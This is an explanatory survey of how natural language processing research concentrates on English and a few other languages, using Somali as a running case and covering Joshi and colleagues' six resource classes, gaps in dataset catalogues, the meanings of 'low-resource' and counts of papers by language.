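# The concentration of language-technology research on a few languages and the neglect of languages of the Global South

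## How languages enter NLP research

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language, such as translation programs, speech recognisers and chatbots. People speak roughly 7,000 languages, but the field does most of its work on a few of them. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem by comparing two national languages, Dutch and Somali. Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, or one article for every 15 speakers. Somali had about 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles, or one for every 3,300 speakers. The Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, which distribute datasets for language research, together listed 69 items with Dutch data and 2 with Somali.

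The conference slides for *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity in the NLP World* (2020) show an English sentence machine-translated into different languages and back. "The tiger moved across the grass" came back from Dutch unchanged, but from Somali as "Beans moved on grass". This is a single example from 2020 systems, but it gives an idea of what the paper's numbers meant for a user.

### What the field produces and where it publishes

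NLP researchers produce datasets, benchmarks, models and findings. A dataset is a collection of text or speech prepared for training or testing. A model is the trained system. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. FLORES-200, for example, has the same sentences in about 200 languages. A system translates them, and a program scores the output by its overlap with a human translation.

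New benchmarks are often built from older ones. Researchers used FLORES-200 sentences to make SIB-200 (sorting sentences by topic) and Belebele (reading comprehension, in 122 languages), so a language missing from FLORES-200 is missing from those as well. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorts African languages by how ready they are for AI safety testing. It puts every language outside FLORES-200 except Nigerian Pidgin in the lowest group, on the ground that there was no standard test for comparing those languages with the rest.

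Conferences matter more than journals in NLP. ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL ("the main conferences" below) are the selective general ones. LREC covers language resources and their evaluation, and is a natural place to present a new dataset for a little-studied language. Workshops are smaller meetings, usually attached to a conference, and some serve particular regions, such as AfricaNLP and AmericasNLP. Two well-known journals are *Computational Linguistics* and *Transactions of the ACL*. Joshi and colleagues argue that exciting work at the leading venues can attract attention, and therefore money, from industry and government.

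The ACL Anthology, an open archive, holds about 140,000 papers from most of these venues, and people who count papers by language usually start there. Joshi and colleagues' collection from 11 venues held 17,844 workshop papers and 5,776 from ACL, so counts with and without workshops measure rather different things. The Anthology also lacks much of what researchers publish elsewhere, for instance at general machine-learning conferences or in national journals.

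### Data, pretraining and transfer

Labelled data carries human annotations, such as a translation of each sentence, a tag on each personal name or the right answer to each question. It is more expensive than unlabelled data, which is plain text or speech, because someone who knows the language has to annotate it. The opening comparison has a figure for each kind because Joshi and colleagues measured labelled data by the catalogued datasets and unlabelled data by Wikipedia. They estimated in 2020 that a competitive translation system needed millions of translated sentences and a competent question-answering system needed around 100,000 questions.

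Systems once learned each task mostly from labelled examples. The usual method now starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune the model, adapting it to particular tasks with much less labelled data. Most of the pretraining text comes from the web. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of web content is in English, while only 5.1 percent of the world's people speak English natively. Pretraining therefore helps languages that have plenty of text but little labelled data, and does very little for languages that lack both.

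Transfer means training a system on some languages and using it on another. If labelled questions exist only in English, developers can pretrain a model on text in a hundred languages, fine-tune it on the English questions and then ask it questions in Somali. Researchers call this "zero-shot" when the model has had no labelled Somali examples. The method still needs Somali text in the pretraining, and it works better between languages with similar structures. Dutch syntax is quite close to that of English, for example, while Somali has a different word order and doubles words or parts of words to mark grammatical distinctions.

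Transfer on its own can leave a system nearly useless. *The African Languages Lab* (2025), a paper on a project to collect data for 40 African languages, reports translation tests in 31 of them with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Before any training on the new data, the model averaged 2.27 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Fine-tuning raised the scores for Swahili, Sesotho and Hausa by more than 40 points on a related scale. A model this small is a hard test for transfer, and larger ones start from a better position, but the large gains suggest that transfer alone had left much missing.

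### From little text to little research: the case of Somali

Somali also shows how a shortage of text can perpetuate itself. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) reports that Somali Wikipedia had 9,021 articles in November 2023. The largest web collection, HPLT v2, held roughly 505 million words of Somali, while English collections run to trillions. Even after its makers had cleaned it, 17.3 percent of the documents were exact duplicates, and more than half of those Dahir checked for garbled characters contained at least one.

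Some Somali text probably never reaches collections of web text because the programs that sort pages by language fail to recognise it. Dahir tested three of these programs on 200 short texts, 40 of them in Somali. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best program scored 0.88 for Somali, while fastText, which is very widely used, scored 0.14. The test was tiny and its margins of error are wide, but filtering the web with fastText would probably discard most of the Somali text.

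The models built on this text are weaker, for two reasons. First, a model splits text into pieces called tokens, and a tokenizer (the program that does the splitting) designed around English breaks Somali words into many small pieces. On the same sentences, Dahir's Somali tokenizer used 40 percent fewer tokens than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Second, the models have little text to learn from. Azime and colleagues ranked 14 African languages by their amount of web text and by how well GPT-4o, a 2024 model, handled them. The rankings agreed closely for sorting text by topic (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely for translation (0.64). The researchers acknowledge that 14 languages is a small sample, and it did not include Somali.

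Weak models attract fewer users. Misra and colleagues found that in 2025, 9.9 percent of working-age people used AI in countries whose dominant language had little data, compared with 21.3 percent elsewhere. Most of that difference is associated with income, electricity, internet access and age. After adjusting for these, they estimated that language accounted for 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the usage rate in the countries with little language data.

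That estimate is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from 4 to 38 percent, and they could not rule out zero with two of the four statistical methods they tried. They also assigned each country a single dominant language, so Benin and Cameroon, where French is an official language, count as well supplied with data. The direction is still plausible, and conversation records support it. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 54,841 regular users of Microsoft's free chatbot between April and September 2024, when models were weaker than they are now. People in Africa and Asia wrote to it in English far more than their countries' knowledge of English would predict, and African languages were almost absent.

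A Somali speaker who writes to a chatbot in English produces no Somali text and gives the company no sign that anyone wants Somali. This is an inference, but researchers have documented how the lack of Somali text hinders their work. *Detection of Somali-written Fake News and Toxic Messages on the Social Media* (2025) identifies the scarcity of text collections and labelled data as a key obstacle to using pretrained models for Somali. Dahir found no documented Somali collection made for pretraining, so each new project had to clean the raw web data again and rediscover the same faults. The cleaning took about an hour on one laptop, but it required an author who could read the results.

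The circle can be broken, sometimes at little cost. *The African Languages Lab* lists 751 million tokens of Somali text and 115 hours of Somali speech. A table in *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (2025) also shows Somali in nine of ten multilingual models. But including a language among a hundred in a model does not give the next researcher a usable dataset.

### Counting languages, speakers and countries

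The number of languages in the world depends on which varieties are counted as separate languages. Ethnologue, the standard reference catalogue, listed 6,909 living languages in 2009 and over 7,000 in its 2026 edition, according to Our World in Data. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) started with 7,139 Ethnologue entries and reduced them to 6,420 by merging dialects and alternative names into their main languages. There is no factual boundary between a dialect and a language, and researchers draw the line in different places. Joshi and colleagues treat Arabic as one language with 300 million speakers, while Azime and colleagues list Egyptian, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic separately. Azime and colleagues also list Central Kanuri twice, once for each of its two scripts.

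Speaker numbers are also rough estimates. Dahir gives Somali 25 million speakers and Dutch 24 million, which reverses the order in the opening comparison. For Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, Joshi and colleagues give 22 million and Dahir gives 57 million. Population growth over a few years cannot explain so wide a gap. It probably reflects old censuses and differences in whether second-language speakers are counted. The contrast between Dutch and Somali holds whichever figures are used, because the gap in resources is so much larger than the uncertainty about speakers, but comparisons with smaller gaps may not hold.

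The Global South means the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, though its boundary is disputed. The term applies to countries rather than languages, so a language can span the boundary. Most speakers of Spanish and Portuguese live in the Global South, but some of these languages' best-known research institutions are outside it.

### How the concern arose

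Many NLP researchers long assumed that a method that worked on English would work on any language. One of them admitted in a blog post, *multilingual not lingual at all* (2006), to having claimed this in print without any experiment, provided there was enough labelled data. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued against the assumption in a workshop paper, *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent* (2009), and then at length in *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP* (2011).

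Papers of the time commonly asserted that their methods "apply" to other languages. Bender replied that a program can run on data from another language and still work badly on it. Developers had unintentionally fitted their systems to English by repeatedly testing designs on English and choosing the ones that did best. They thought the systems were neutral because they had not written any rules of English grammar into them.

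Her main example was the n-gram model, then a basic tool, which predicts a word from the few words before it by counting how often such sequences occur. It works well for English because English words change form very little, so the same sequences recur, and because word order is fairly fixed, so words that depend on each other tend to be close together. In a language where one verb has a great many forms, each form is rare and the counts become too small to use. In a language with free word order, related words are often too far apart to fall within the short sequences the model counts.

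A second example was a program that split words into their meaningful parts. Its designers tested it on four languages, which was unusual at the time. It scored 79.4 on English, 66.5 on Finnish and 66.2 on Turkish. The program looked for roots that stood alone as words, but Finnish and Turkish verb roots seldom do. In both languages, the vowels of many endings also change to match the root, and Bender suspected that the program treated variants of one ending as different endings.

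Bender granted that some gaps in performance arise because a task is harder in some languages. English spelling, for example, makes it hard to predict how a word sounds. But she argued that nobody could tell these gaps from others without testing, and that few researchers tested. Among 217 papers from two conferences in 2008 and 2009, she found two that tested their method on a varied set of languages not used to develop it. Of the 45 papers at the second conference that dealt only with English, 33 did not name the language explicitly. She asked authors to name the language they study, even when it is English, and this advice later became known as the "Bender Rule".

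N-gram models are largely out of use. Current models handle parts of words and much longer stretches of text, which reduces both faults she described. The argument does not depend on those faults, though, because a tokenizer that cuts Somali into fragments, like an n-gram model, contains no rules of English.

Bender had looked at two conferences, and between 2019 and 2022 other researchers counted on a larger scale. Joshi and colleagues searched papers from 11 venues for the names of languages, and sorted the languages into six classes by the amount of data each had. Ranathunga and de Silva added datasets from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, and checked which languages Facebook, Google Translate and two popular multilingual models supported. A search for names counts a paper that lists Somali among a hundred languages the same as a paper about Somali. When mentions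 of Somali finally began to rise, Joshi and colleagues attributed the increase to papers on zero-shot learning.

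## What "low-resource" means and how languages are classed

Researchers call a language "low-resource" when it has little data or few tools for NLP, but they seldom say how little. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) used a language model to search for the term and its near-synonyms in the titles and abstracts of ACL Anthology papers. It found 4,789 papers that applied these terms to a total of 1,073 languages, which had from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers. The best-known attempt at a more exact classification is the taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues (2020), which researchers still use to sort languages.

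### The six classes

Joshi and colleagues measured 2,485 languages in the same way as Dutch and Somali, by counting each language's Wikipedia pages and its labelled datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA). They counted each dataset as one, whatever its size, because sizes are hard to compare when speech is measured in hours and translations in sentence pairs. They chose the two catalogues because their datasets meet established quality standards, and Wikipedia because it is free and multilingual models of the time were trained on it.

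They then plotted the languages on these two axes and drew curves around six groups. The paper states no numerical cut-offs.

| Class | Name in the paper | Data | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Wallisian |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled, almost no labelled | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
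| 2 | The Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Much unlabelled, too little labelled | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Unlabelled data close to class 5, less labelled | 18 | 1.6 billion | Dutch, Vietnamese |
| 5 | The Winners | The most of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Class 0 has 88 percent of the languages on the list but about 15 percent of the speakers. The seven languages of class 5 have about a third of the speakers. The list omits more than half of the world's languages, and most of those would also belong in class 0. Ranathunga and de Silva rebuilt the classes for 6,420 languages and placed 6,134 of them in class 0.

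Joshi and colleagues also used the classes to examine which kinds of grammar NLP systems had been exposed to. The World Atlas of Language Structures, a database covering 2,679 languages, records 192 features, such as the order of verb and object. Each feature has several possible categories, 1,139 in all. Of these, 549 occur in classes 0 to 2 but in no language of classes 3 to 5. None of the 549 concern the order of verb and object, but 23 concern how languages with subject-verb-object order combine several negatives. The database covers only 38 languages for that feature, including Wolof and Icelandic.

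A model trained on well-supplied languages and applied to others may therefore encounter patterns that were absent from its training data. Joshi and colleagues compared published error rates for systems that match English sentences with their translations. The error rate was 60.7 percent for Amharic, which has nine features with a category missing from the better-supplied languages, and 7.8 percent for Arabic, a related language with no such features.

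This comparison is weak evidence about grammar, because Arabic also has far more data. Breton had fewer of these features than Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria (seven against eight), but more than twice the error rate. The figure of 549 also needs care, because classes 3 to 5 contain only 53 languages, against 2,432 in classes 0 to 2, and almost any 53 languages would lack many of the rarer categories. Joshi and colleagues did not report how many a random 53 would lack. Still, testing a method only on well-supplied languages leaves nearly half of the recorded categories untested, which quantifies the gap that Bender had described.

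### Sorting by speakers instead of data

Ranathunga and de Silva started with Ethnologue's data on speakers, which gives each language a size (large, mid-sized or small) and a level of vitality. A language is "institutional" if institutions beyond the home sustain it, "stable" if children still normally learn it at home without such support, and "endangered" if children no longer normally learn it there. The last level is "extinct". Ten of the 12 possible combinations contain languages. The biggest group is small endangered languages, with 2,162, while only 217 languages are large and institutional.

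The two ways of sorting agree at the extremes. All seven languages in class 5 are large and institutional, and 331 of the 332 extinct languages are in class 0. But class 0 also contains 75 of the 217 large institutional languages, so it can include both a language for which a government is planning school software and a language with no living speakers that a linguist is documenting.

Ranathunga and de Silva then checked how much the classes depend on the catalogues. They built them once with Wikipedia, LDC and ELRA, and again after adding datasets from Hugging Face, using counts from late 2021. The addition moved 87 languages to another class, 84 of them upward. Welsh rose from class 1 to 3 and Azerbaijani from 1 to 4, while 73 languages, including Somali, Igbo and Breton, rose only from class 1 to 2. Afrikaans, Bosnian and Croatian moved down. Adding datasets cannot reduce a language's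 count, so the boundaries between the classes must have shifted too.

No language left class 0 or entered class 5. The middle classes changed much more, with class 2 growing from 22 languages to 97. The choice of catalogue therefore strongly affects whether a language is placed in class 1 or class 2, but probably has little effect on whether it is placed in class 0 or 5.

Languages in the same class can also differ greatly in speakers, status and technological support. Gujarati, in India, and Gorontalo, in Indonesia, were both in class 1. Gujarati has 56 million native speakers and institutional status. Google Translate, Facebook and the popular multilingual models of the time all included it, and 189 papers in the ACL Anthology mentioned it. Gorontalo has 1 million native speakers and is endangered. None of those services or models included it, and no Anthology paper mentioned it. After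 Hugging Face was added to the classification, Gujarati moved to class 2 while Gorontalo stayed in class 1.

Some languages are misplaced because of their names. Joshi and colleagues had separate entries for "Sinhala" and "Sinhalese", two names for the main language of Sri Lanka. This divided the language's resources, and one entry was placed in class 0 and the other in class 1. Malay has a similar problem in Massoud and Ahmadi's index. It has about 250 million speakers there but scores only 24 out of 100, because researchers file most of the data for the wider group of Malay varieties under Indonesian, which ranks 11th in the world.

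### Datasets that the catalogues miss

A dataset enters a catalogue only if its makers submit it or the catalogue's staff select it, and many makers do not submit theirs. Ranathunga and de Silva read the first 100 papers from the 2022 LREC conference. Of these, 56 presented new datasets, and 5 had put them in a public repository. Far more had released their data in some other way, often on a personal page. In a survey of 81 researchers, 21 said that their data was already on a personal or institutional site and that they could not be bothered to upload it again. Another 13 had not known that free repositories existed. Cost matters too, since the LDC and ELRA charge for some of their data.

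Tan and Duan (2026), in *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, estimated how much the catalogues miss. They took the 200 most widely spoken languages and calculated a Resource Density Index, the number of catalogued datasets per million speakers:

RDI = datasets ÷ (speakers ÷ 1,000,000)

They did this separately for the LDC and for the LRE Map, a register developed under ELRA in which authors enter their own resources, and averaged the two results. Indonesian, for example, has 252.4 million speakers and 31 datasets in the LRE Map, or 0.12 datasets per million speakers. Its 3 datasets in the LDC give 0.01, so its average is 0.07. The index was zero for 118 of the 200 languages and below 0.1, or less than one dataset per ten million speakers, for another 23.

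For each of these 141 languages, they collected up to 400 papers from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and followed citations to and from those papers. A language model picked out citations that seemed to refer to a dataset in that language, which gave 812 candidates. People then checked each candidate, removing 101 that they could not confirm and 44 that were something else, such as a dictionary or a software library. Merging 58 duplicates left 609 datasets in 53 languages.

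| Language | Speakers (millions) | LRE Map | LDC | Found in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 252.4 | 31 | 3 | 196 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 120.7 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Gujarati | 62.5 | 11 | 0 | 17 |
| Min Nan Chinese | 45.8 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Nepali | 33.1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Somali | 24.7 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Setswana | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The catalogues are less complete for some languages than for others, so multiplying every count by the same factor would not correct them. Nepali and Setswana had nothing in either catalogue but turned out to have more datasets than Gujarati, which had 11. Somali had two catalogued datasets, the same number that Joshi and colleagues reported in 2020. The search found six, which is still very few for a language with 25 million speakers.

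The search missed some datasets. It found two for Min Nan Chinese, although the LDC lists seven. It also relied mostly on papers in English, and Tan and Duan came across important Indonesian datasets that researchers had first described in Indonesian. The search found no datasets for 88 of the 141 languages. Some of these languages may have data that an English-language search cannot reach, but many probably have none.

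A dataset that exists may also be out of reach. Only 356 of the 609 datasets had a working link that let anyone obtain the data. For the other 253, the link was dead or missing, or access depended on an institution or a payment. A count of every cited dataset therefore overstates what a student in Mogadishu without a university subscription can use.

### What a low-resource language is short of

These counts all concern data, but researchers also use "low-resource" for other kinds of shortage. For *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) gathered 868 papers with "low-resource" or "under-resource" in the title or abstract. In about 27 percent, the term referred to a task or subject area with little labelled data, whatever the language. In about 12 percent, the researchers had created the shortage by discarding part of the data for a well-supplied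 language.

Experiments that simulate a shortage of data are convenient, but they leave out some of the difficulty of working with a truly low-resource language. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) calls its own simulated shortages "data-constrained" instead of "low-resource" and gives three reasons. The languages it uses have large bilingual dictionaries. Their remaining text still covers many subjects, whereas text in a truly low-resource language often comes from a few sources, such as scripture, government documents or Wikipedia. They also have benchmarks, so researchers can tell whether a method has worked.

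Nigatu and colleagues then read 150 of the papers that dealt with actual low-resource languages and noted what each language was said to lack. The most common answer was data, which meant labelled data in some papers and online text, digitised text or benchmarks in others. A language can have plenty of one and little of another. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) describes Persian as "annotation-scarce", because shortages of usable labels recur across many tasks, and treats data volume as only one part of what a language needs.

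Other papers cited a small number of speakers, but researchers also describe Quechua as low-resource, and millions of people in South America speak it. A shortage of experts is a separate factor. One of the surveyed papers attributed the lack of attention to Amharic, which has tens of millions of speakers, partly to a scarcity of trained researchers.

The surveyed papers also mentioned money and official status. A community may be willing to provide data but unable to pay for the work. Nigatu and colleagues suggest the older term "low-affluence" for such languages. It is based on the "gross language product", which multiplies the number of native speakers in each country by that country's income per person. They suggest "politically disadvantaged" for languages that governments and the main media do not use because of political pressure. One paper, for instance, described Mexico's Indigenous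 languages as absent from schools, government, public services and the media. Some papers also discussed whether speakers have a say in what researchers build.

Cherokee and Kalaallisut (Greenlandic), both in class 1, show why the differences matter. About 2,000 of the roughly 300,000 Cherokee people in the United States speak Cherokee, and Ethnologue lists it as endangered. But its digital support is "vital", the second-highest of five grades, meaning it has several kinds of language software, including some for speech. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and is Greenland's official language and a language of instruction in its schools, but its digital support is one grade lower.

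Cherokee and Kalaallisut need different kinds of support, but defining "low-resource" as short of data implies the same remedy for both, which is to collect more. Collecting more Cherokee data would place further demands on the language's 2,000 speakers without adding new ones. Nigatu and colleagues argue that reviving the language should come first. Cherokee has so few speakers partly because US federal policies up to 1948 forced Indigenous children to assimilate and punished pupils for speaking their own languages. Kalaallisut already has the support of schools and public money, so concentrating on digital text and tools makes more sense there.

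Nigatu and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the point, so the examples do not show how often languages in one class differ this much. But researchers can follow their advice in a single sentence, by stating which shortage "low-resource" refers to. For Cherokee, specifying the shortage would change what a funder ought to pay for.

### Which uses of the classes hold up in 2026

The most thorough recent check is Massoud and Ahmadi's ABAQUS, which scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource. Presence in multilingual models carries 25 percent of the weight, text collections and benchmarks about 21 percent each, translated text 17 percent, and grammars and dictionaries about 8 percent each. Most of the counts are on a logarithmic scale, so the first few resources add the most. For example, a language that appears in three of the nine benchmarks gets ln(4) ÷ ln(10),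 or 0.60, of the possible benchmark score rather than a third.

They compared their scores with the six classes for the 1,882 languages that appear in both. The scores closely matched the order of the classes, with the median rising from 7.7 in class 0 to 95.7 in class 5. In 96.2 percent of pairs of languages from different classes, the language in the higher class had the higher score. The classes are therefore still a reasonable way to compare large groups of languages, or to check whether a benchmark leans towards well-supplied ones.

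*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) tested whether language models asked to write long texts in 141 languages kept to the requested language. All the models did so in class 5 and performed similarly in classes 2 to 4, but they differed clearly in classes 0 and 1. A test limited to the better-supplied classes would therefore have shown little difference between them.

The classes are much less reliable for a single language. They account for 61 percent of the variation in ABAQUS scores, and scores within class 0 alone range from 0 to 60. In the comparison, 47.3 percent of class 0 languages now have at least one digital resource, so "class 0" no longer means that a language has no digital data or tools. These resources may still be very limited, since ABAQUS records whether a resource exists, not its quality. For 452 languages in the whole index, the only digital resource is inclusion in one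 translation model, Omnilingual MT.

Performance varies within the other classes too. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) measures how much models' performance drops when the evidence they read is in another language. Among the factors it compares, resource class had the strongest association with the drop. But Swahili and Xhosa are both in class 2, and the drop was fairly small for Swahili and larger for Xhosa. Although the study covered very few languages, this difference shows that a language's class does not determine how well a model will handle it.

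A better overall score would not solve this. Massoud and Ahmadi found that coverage in text collections alone predicted translation quality better (rank correlation 0.49) than a combination of all six resources (0.37). Anyone planning a translation system should look at the text available for that language rather than its class.

Studies that divide the classes into "low" and "high" are also hard to compare, because they use different cutoffs. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews 33 papers in which language models grade text, and counts classes 0 to 3 as low-resource. By that definition, 19 of the papers included at least one low-resource language, but only 13 would if class 3 were excluded. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, puts class 3 in a middle group. Indonesian, with its 196 datasets,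 is therefore low-resource in one study and mid-resource in the other.

Some researchers have changed the measure itself. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that the amount of text in Common Crawl, a very large public collection of web pages, is a better guide than Wikipedia. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, point out that the six classes date from before modern language models. They sort languages by the number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection drawn from Common Crawl, and attach a method to each tier:

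- Up to 5 million words: translate the user's question into English and the answer back.
- From 5 million to 2 billion: train an existing model further on text in the language.
- From 2 billion to 100 billion: make light adjustments to an existing model.
- Above 100 billion: the language already has comprehensive support.

HPLT v2 contains 505 million words of Somali. If FineWeb2 contains about as much, Somali belongs in the second tier, and a developer knows roughly what to try. This makes the tier more practical than a class number, but a word count leaves out labelled data, and Zamir and colleagues call their boundaries indicative.

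Neither system measures how many people a shortage affects. Zamir and colleagues found a strong web presence for Icelandic, which has a small population, and a weak one for Saraiki and Kituba, which have millions of speakers. In ABAQUS, the rank correlation between a language's score and its number of speakers is only 0.46, and Basque and Welsh score far higher than expected for their populations.

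## How many papers each language gets

Research attention is the amount of published research that involves a language, usually counted in papers. The ACL Anthology does not record which languages a paper studies, so anyone counting has to work them out, and the available methods differ most in their results for English.

### Searching for language names

The easiest method is to search paper titles for language names. Mohammad (2019), in *The State of NLP Literature*, took 122 prominent languages from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, and searched for their names in the titles of 44,896 papers, the whole Anthology in June 2019 apart from items such as prefaces and programmes. Chinese came first with 1,952 titles, followed by English (1,339), French (784), Japanese (772) and Arabic (625). Basque had 66, Swahili 8 and Javanese 1. Akan, Ewe and Lingala had none.

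English came second only because authors seldom put it in a title. It appeared in 3 percent of the titles, although Mohammad notes that far more work is on English than on any other language. Authors tend to name a language in the title when it is the subject of the paper, so the figure for Swahili leaves out papers that tested a method on Swahili among other languages. The counts also depend on the name listed for each language. The list had "Sinhalese", which appeared in no title, but researchers usually write "Sinhala". Mandarin (237 titles) and Chinese had separate entries, as did Tagalog and Filipino.

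Searching the full text of papers finds many more languages. Joshi and colleagues did this, as did Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, when the Anthology held more than 60,000 papers. They searched for each language's English names, its speakers' own name for it and its codes in two standard catalogues.

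The drawback of searching for language names is false hits, because many of the names have other meanings. Even, a language of Siberia, and She, a language of southern China, are also common English words. Other language names match places (Sydney, Colorado), parts of authors' names (Kim, Ali) or mathematical notation. Blasi and colleagues filtered out such matches. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024), which searched titles and abstracts for 6,419 languages, dropped 130 of them. This avoids false hits but also leaves any real research on those languages out of the count.

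A paper that mentions a language does not necessarily study it. *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* (Ducel, Fort and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers also mention languages they hope to work on later and languages that colleagues have already studied. A full-text count is therefore closer to an upper limit for most languages, and a title count is closer to a lower limit.

English has by far the most papers in the ranking by Blasi and colleagues. A few Western European languages follow, particularly German, French and Spanish, along with Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Their chart labels the 22 languages with the most papers. Sixteen are European, and the others are Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. None comes from sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia. Latin is among the 22, probably in part because papers use phrases such as "Latin script".

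Ranathunga and de Silva applied the same kind of search to a later copy of the Anthology. Their figures add up to 764 of 6,420 languages, or about 12 percent, that met the very low bar of appearing in at least one paper. Of the 217 large languages with institutional support, 134 did.

### Unnamed English and the Bender Rule

Bender repeated her advice in a 2019 blog post: "Always name the language(s) you're working on." She worried that readers would assume methods tested only on English were general, but papers that don't name English as their language are also harder to count.

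Ducel and colleagues measured how often authors follow the rule of naming the language they study. One of them read 550 papers from LREC and 420 from ACL, and accepted a single mention of the language anywhere in the paper. The language was named in 90 percent of the LREC papers and 55 percent of the ACL papers. Another 13 percent of the ACL papers did not need to name one, for example because they were theoretical, and the remaining 32 percent should have but did not. The researchers then trained a program on these labels and ran it on all 13,931 usable papers from the two conferences. It classified 40 percent of the ACL papers as not naming the language studied, compared with 45 percent in the sample.

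The sample takes ten papers from each ACL conference since 1979, so it gives old and small conferences the same weight as recent ones. Ducel and colleagues also saw an improvement at ACL in 2020, which they thought might be due to the blog post. The 32 percent figure may therefore be too high for current papers, but it is a reason for caution about any count that covers several decades.

Suppose a conference has 80 papers on English, 10 on Chinese and 10 on German, and 30 of the English papers do not name the language. A search for language names then finds 70 papers, 50 of them on English. English appears to have a 71 percent share instead of 80 percent, so the conference looks more diverse than it is. A full-text search also overcounts English, because papers on Chinese or German often mention it in passing. Nobody can tell from the totals which error is larger.

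Some researchers assume that a paper with no named language is about English. This is usually right, but it also counts theoretical papers as papers about English. Relying on a ready-made label is also a mistake. *The ACL OCL Corpus* (Rohatgi, Qin and colleagues, 2023) released the text of 73,285 Anthology papers with a field called "language". The field gives the language the paper is written in, so a paper in English about Igbo is labelled "English".

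### Reading the papers

People can instead read the papers and label them. In *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) labelled the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021, out of 779 in the main conference, and found that 69.4 percent of these 461 tested their methods only on English.

The share of papers using only English varied widely by subject. None of the 58 papers in the track for translation and multilingual work used English alone, and excluding that track raises the conference's share to about 79 percent. The share was 90.5 percent for dialogue systems, 91.7 percent for summarisation and 100 percent for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. Even in the track for new datasets and evaluation methods, 77.1 percent of the papers used only English.

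Ruder and colleagues explain this with "square one", their name for the experiment that most NLP researchers think of as normal. In this experiment, researchers train a standard model on English data and try to raise its accuracy. Those who want to do something new usually change only one part of it. Researchers who add languages tend to measure only accuracy, while those who study fairness or how a model reaches its answers tend to stay with English. Only 6.1 percent of the papers contributed to more than one of four areas: multilingual work, fairness, efficiency and interpretability. Most of these combined efficiency with multilingual work.

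A language can have dozens of papers on translation and none on whether a system treats its speakers fairly, so a paper count does not show which topics have been studied. Five of the six papers in the ethics track at ACL 2021 used only English.

Labelling papers by hand is more accurate than searching them for language names, but still inexact. For *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026) each labelled the same random sample of 431 papers from the ACL OCL collection. They gave identical lists of languages for 73 percent of the papers. They agreed less often about English (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about Portuguese (0.91), presumably because authors who study Portuguese name the language in their papers.

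In the final count, 204 papers involved English, or 47 percent of the sample. Chinese followed with 58, Japanese with 43, German with 42, French with 36 and Arabic with 35. English has a much smaller share here than at ACL 2021, probably because the sample includes workshops, LREC and older papers.

Hand labelling is also slow, so researchers have started to use language models. GPT-4o mini did best in Gagnier and Kirubakaran's tests. It listed exactly the right languages for 65 percent of papers, not far below the agreement between the two human labellers. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so for 26 percent because it listed far too many languages. Both models were already old by 2026.

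The largest recent count, *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026), covers 7,906 papers with public reviews, mostly from the EMNLP conferences of 2023 to 2025 and ACL 2025. It used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify each paper's languages from its title, abstract and reviews. The model was right for 93 of 100 papers that the researchers had labelled themselves.

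It classed 6,152 papers, or 78 percent, as dealing only with English. Another 903 named several languages, and 333 described themselves as multilingual without saying which languages they covered. Only 350 papers, or 4.4 percent, were about a single language other than English, and 178 of those were about Chinese. Arabic had 27, German 18, Korean 16, Japanese 14 and Bengali 11. The remaining 172 single-language papers, about 2 percent of the total, covered all languages other than English and Chinese.

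The 78 percent figure may be slightly too high. The model labelled a paper as English when the abstract named no language but used a well-known English benchmark, and in the check it wrongly gave that label to both papers that involved no language. The collection also contains only papers whose reviews are public. For these reasons, the difference from the 69.4 percent at ACL 2021 is not good evidence that the share of English has grown.

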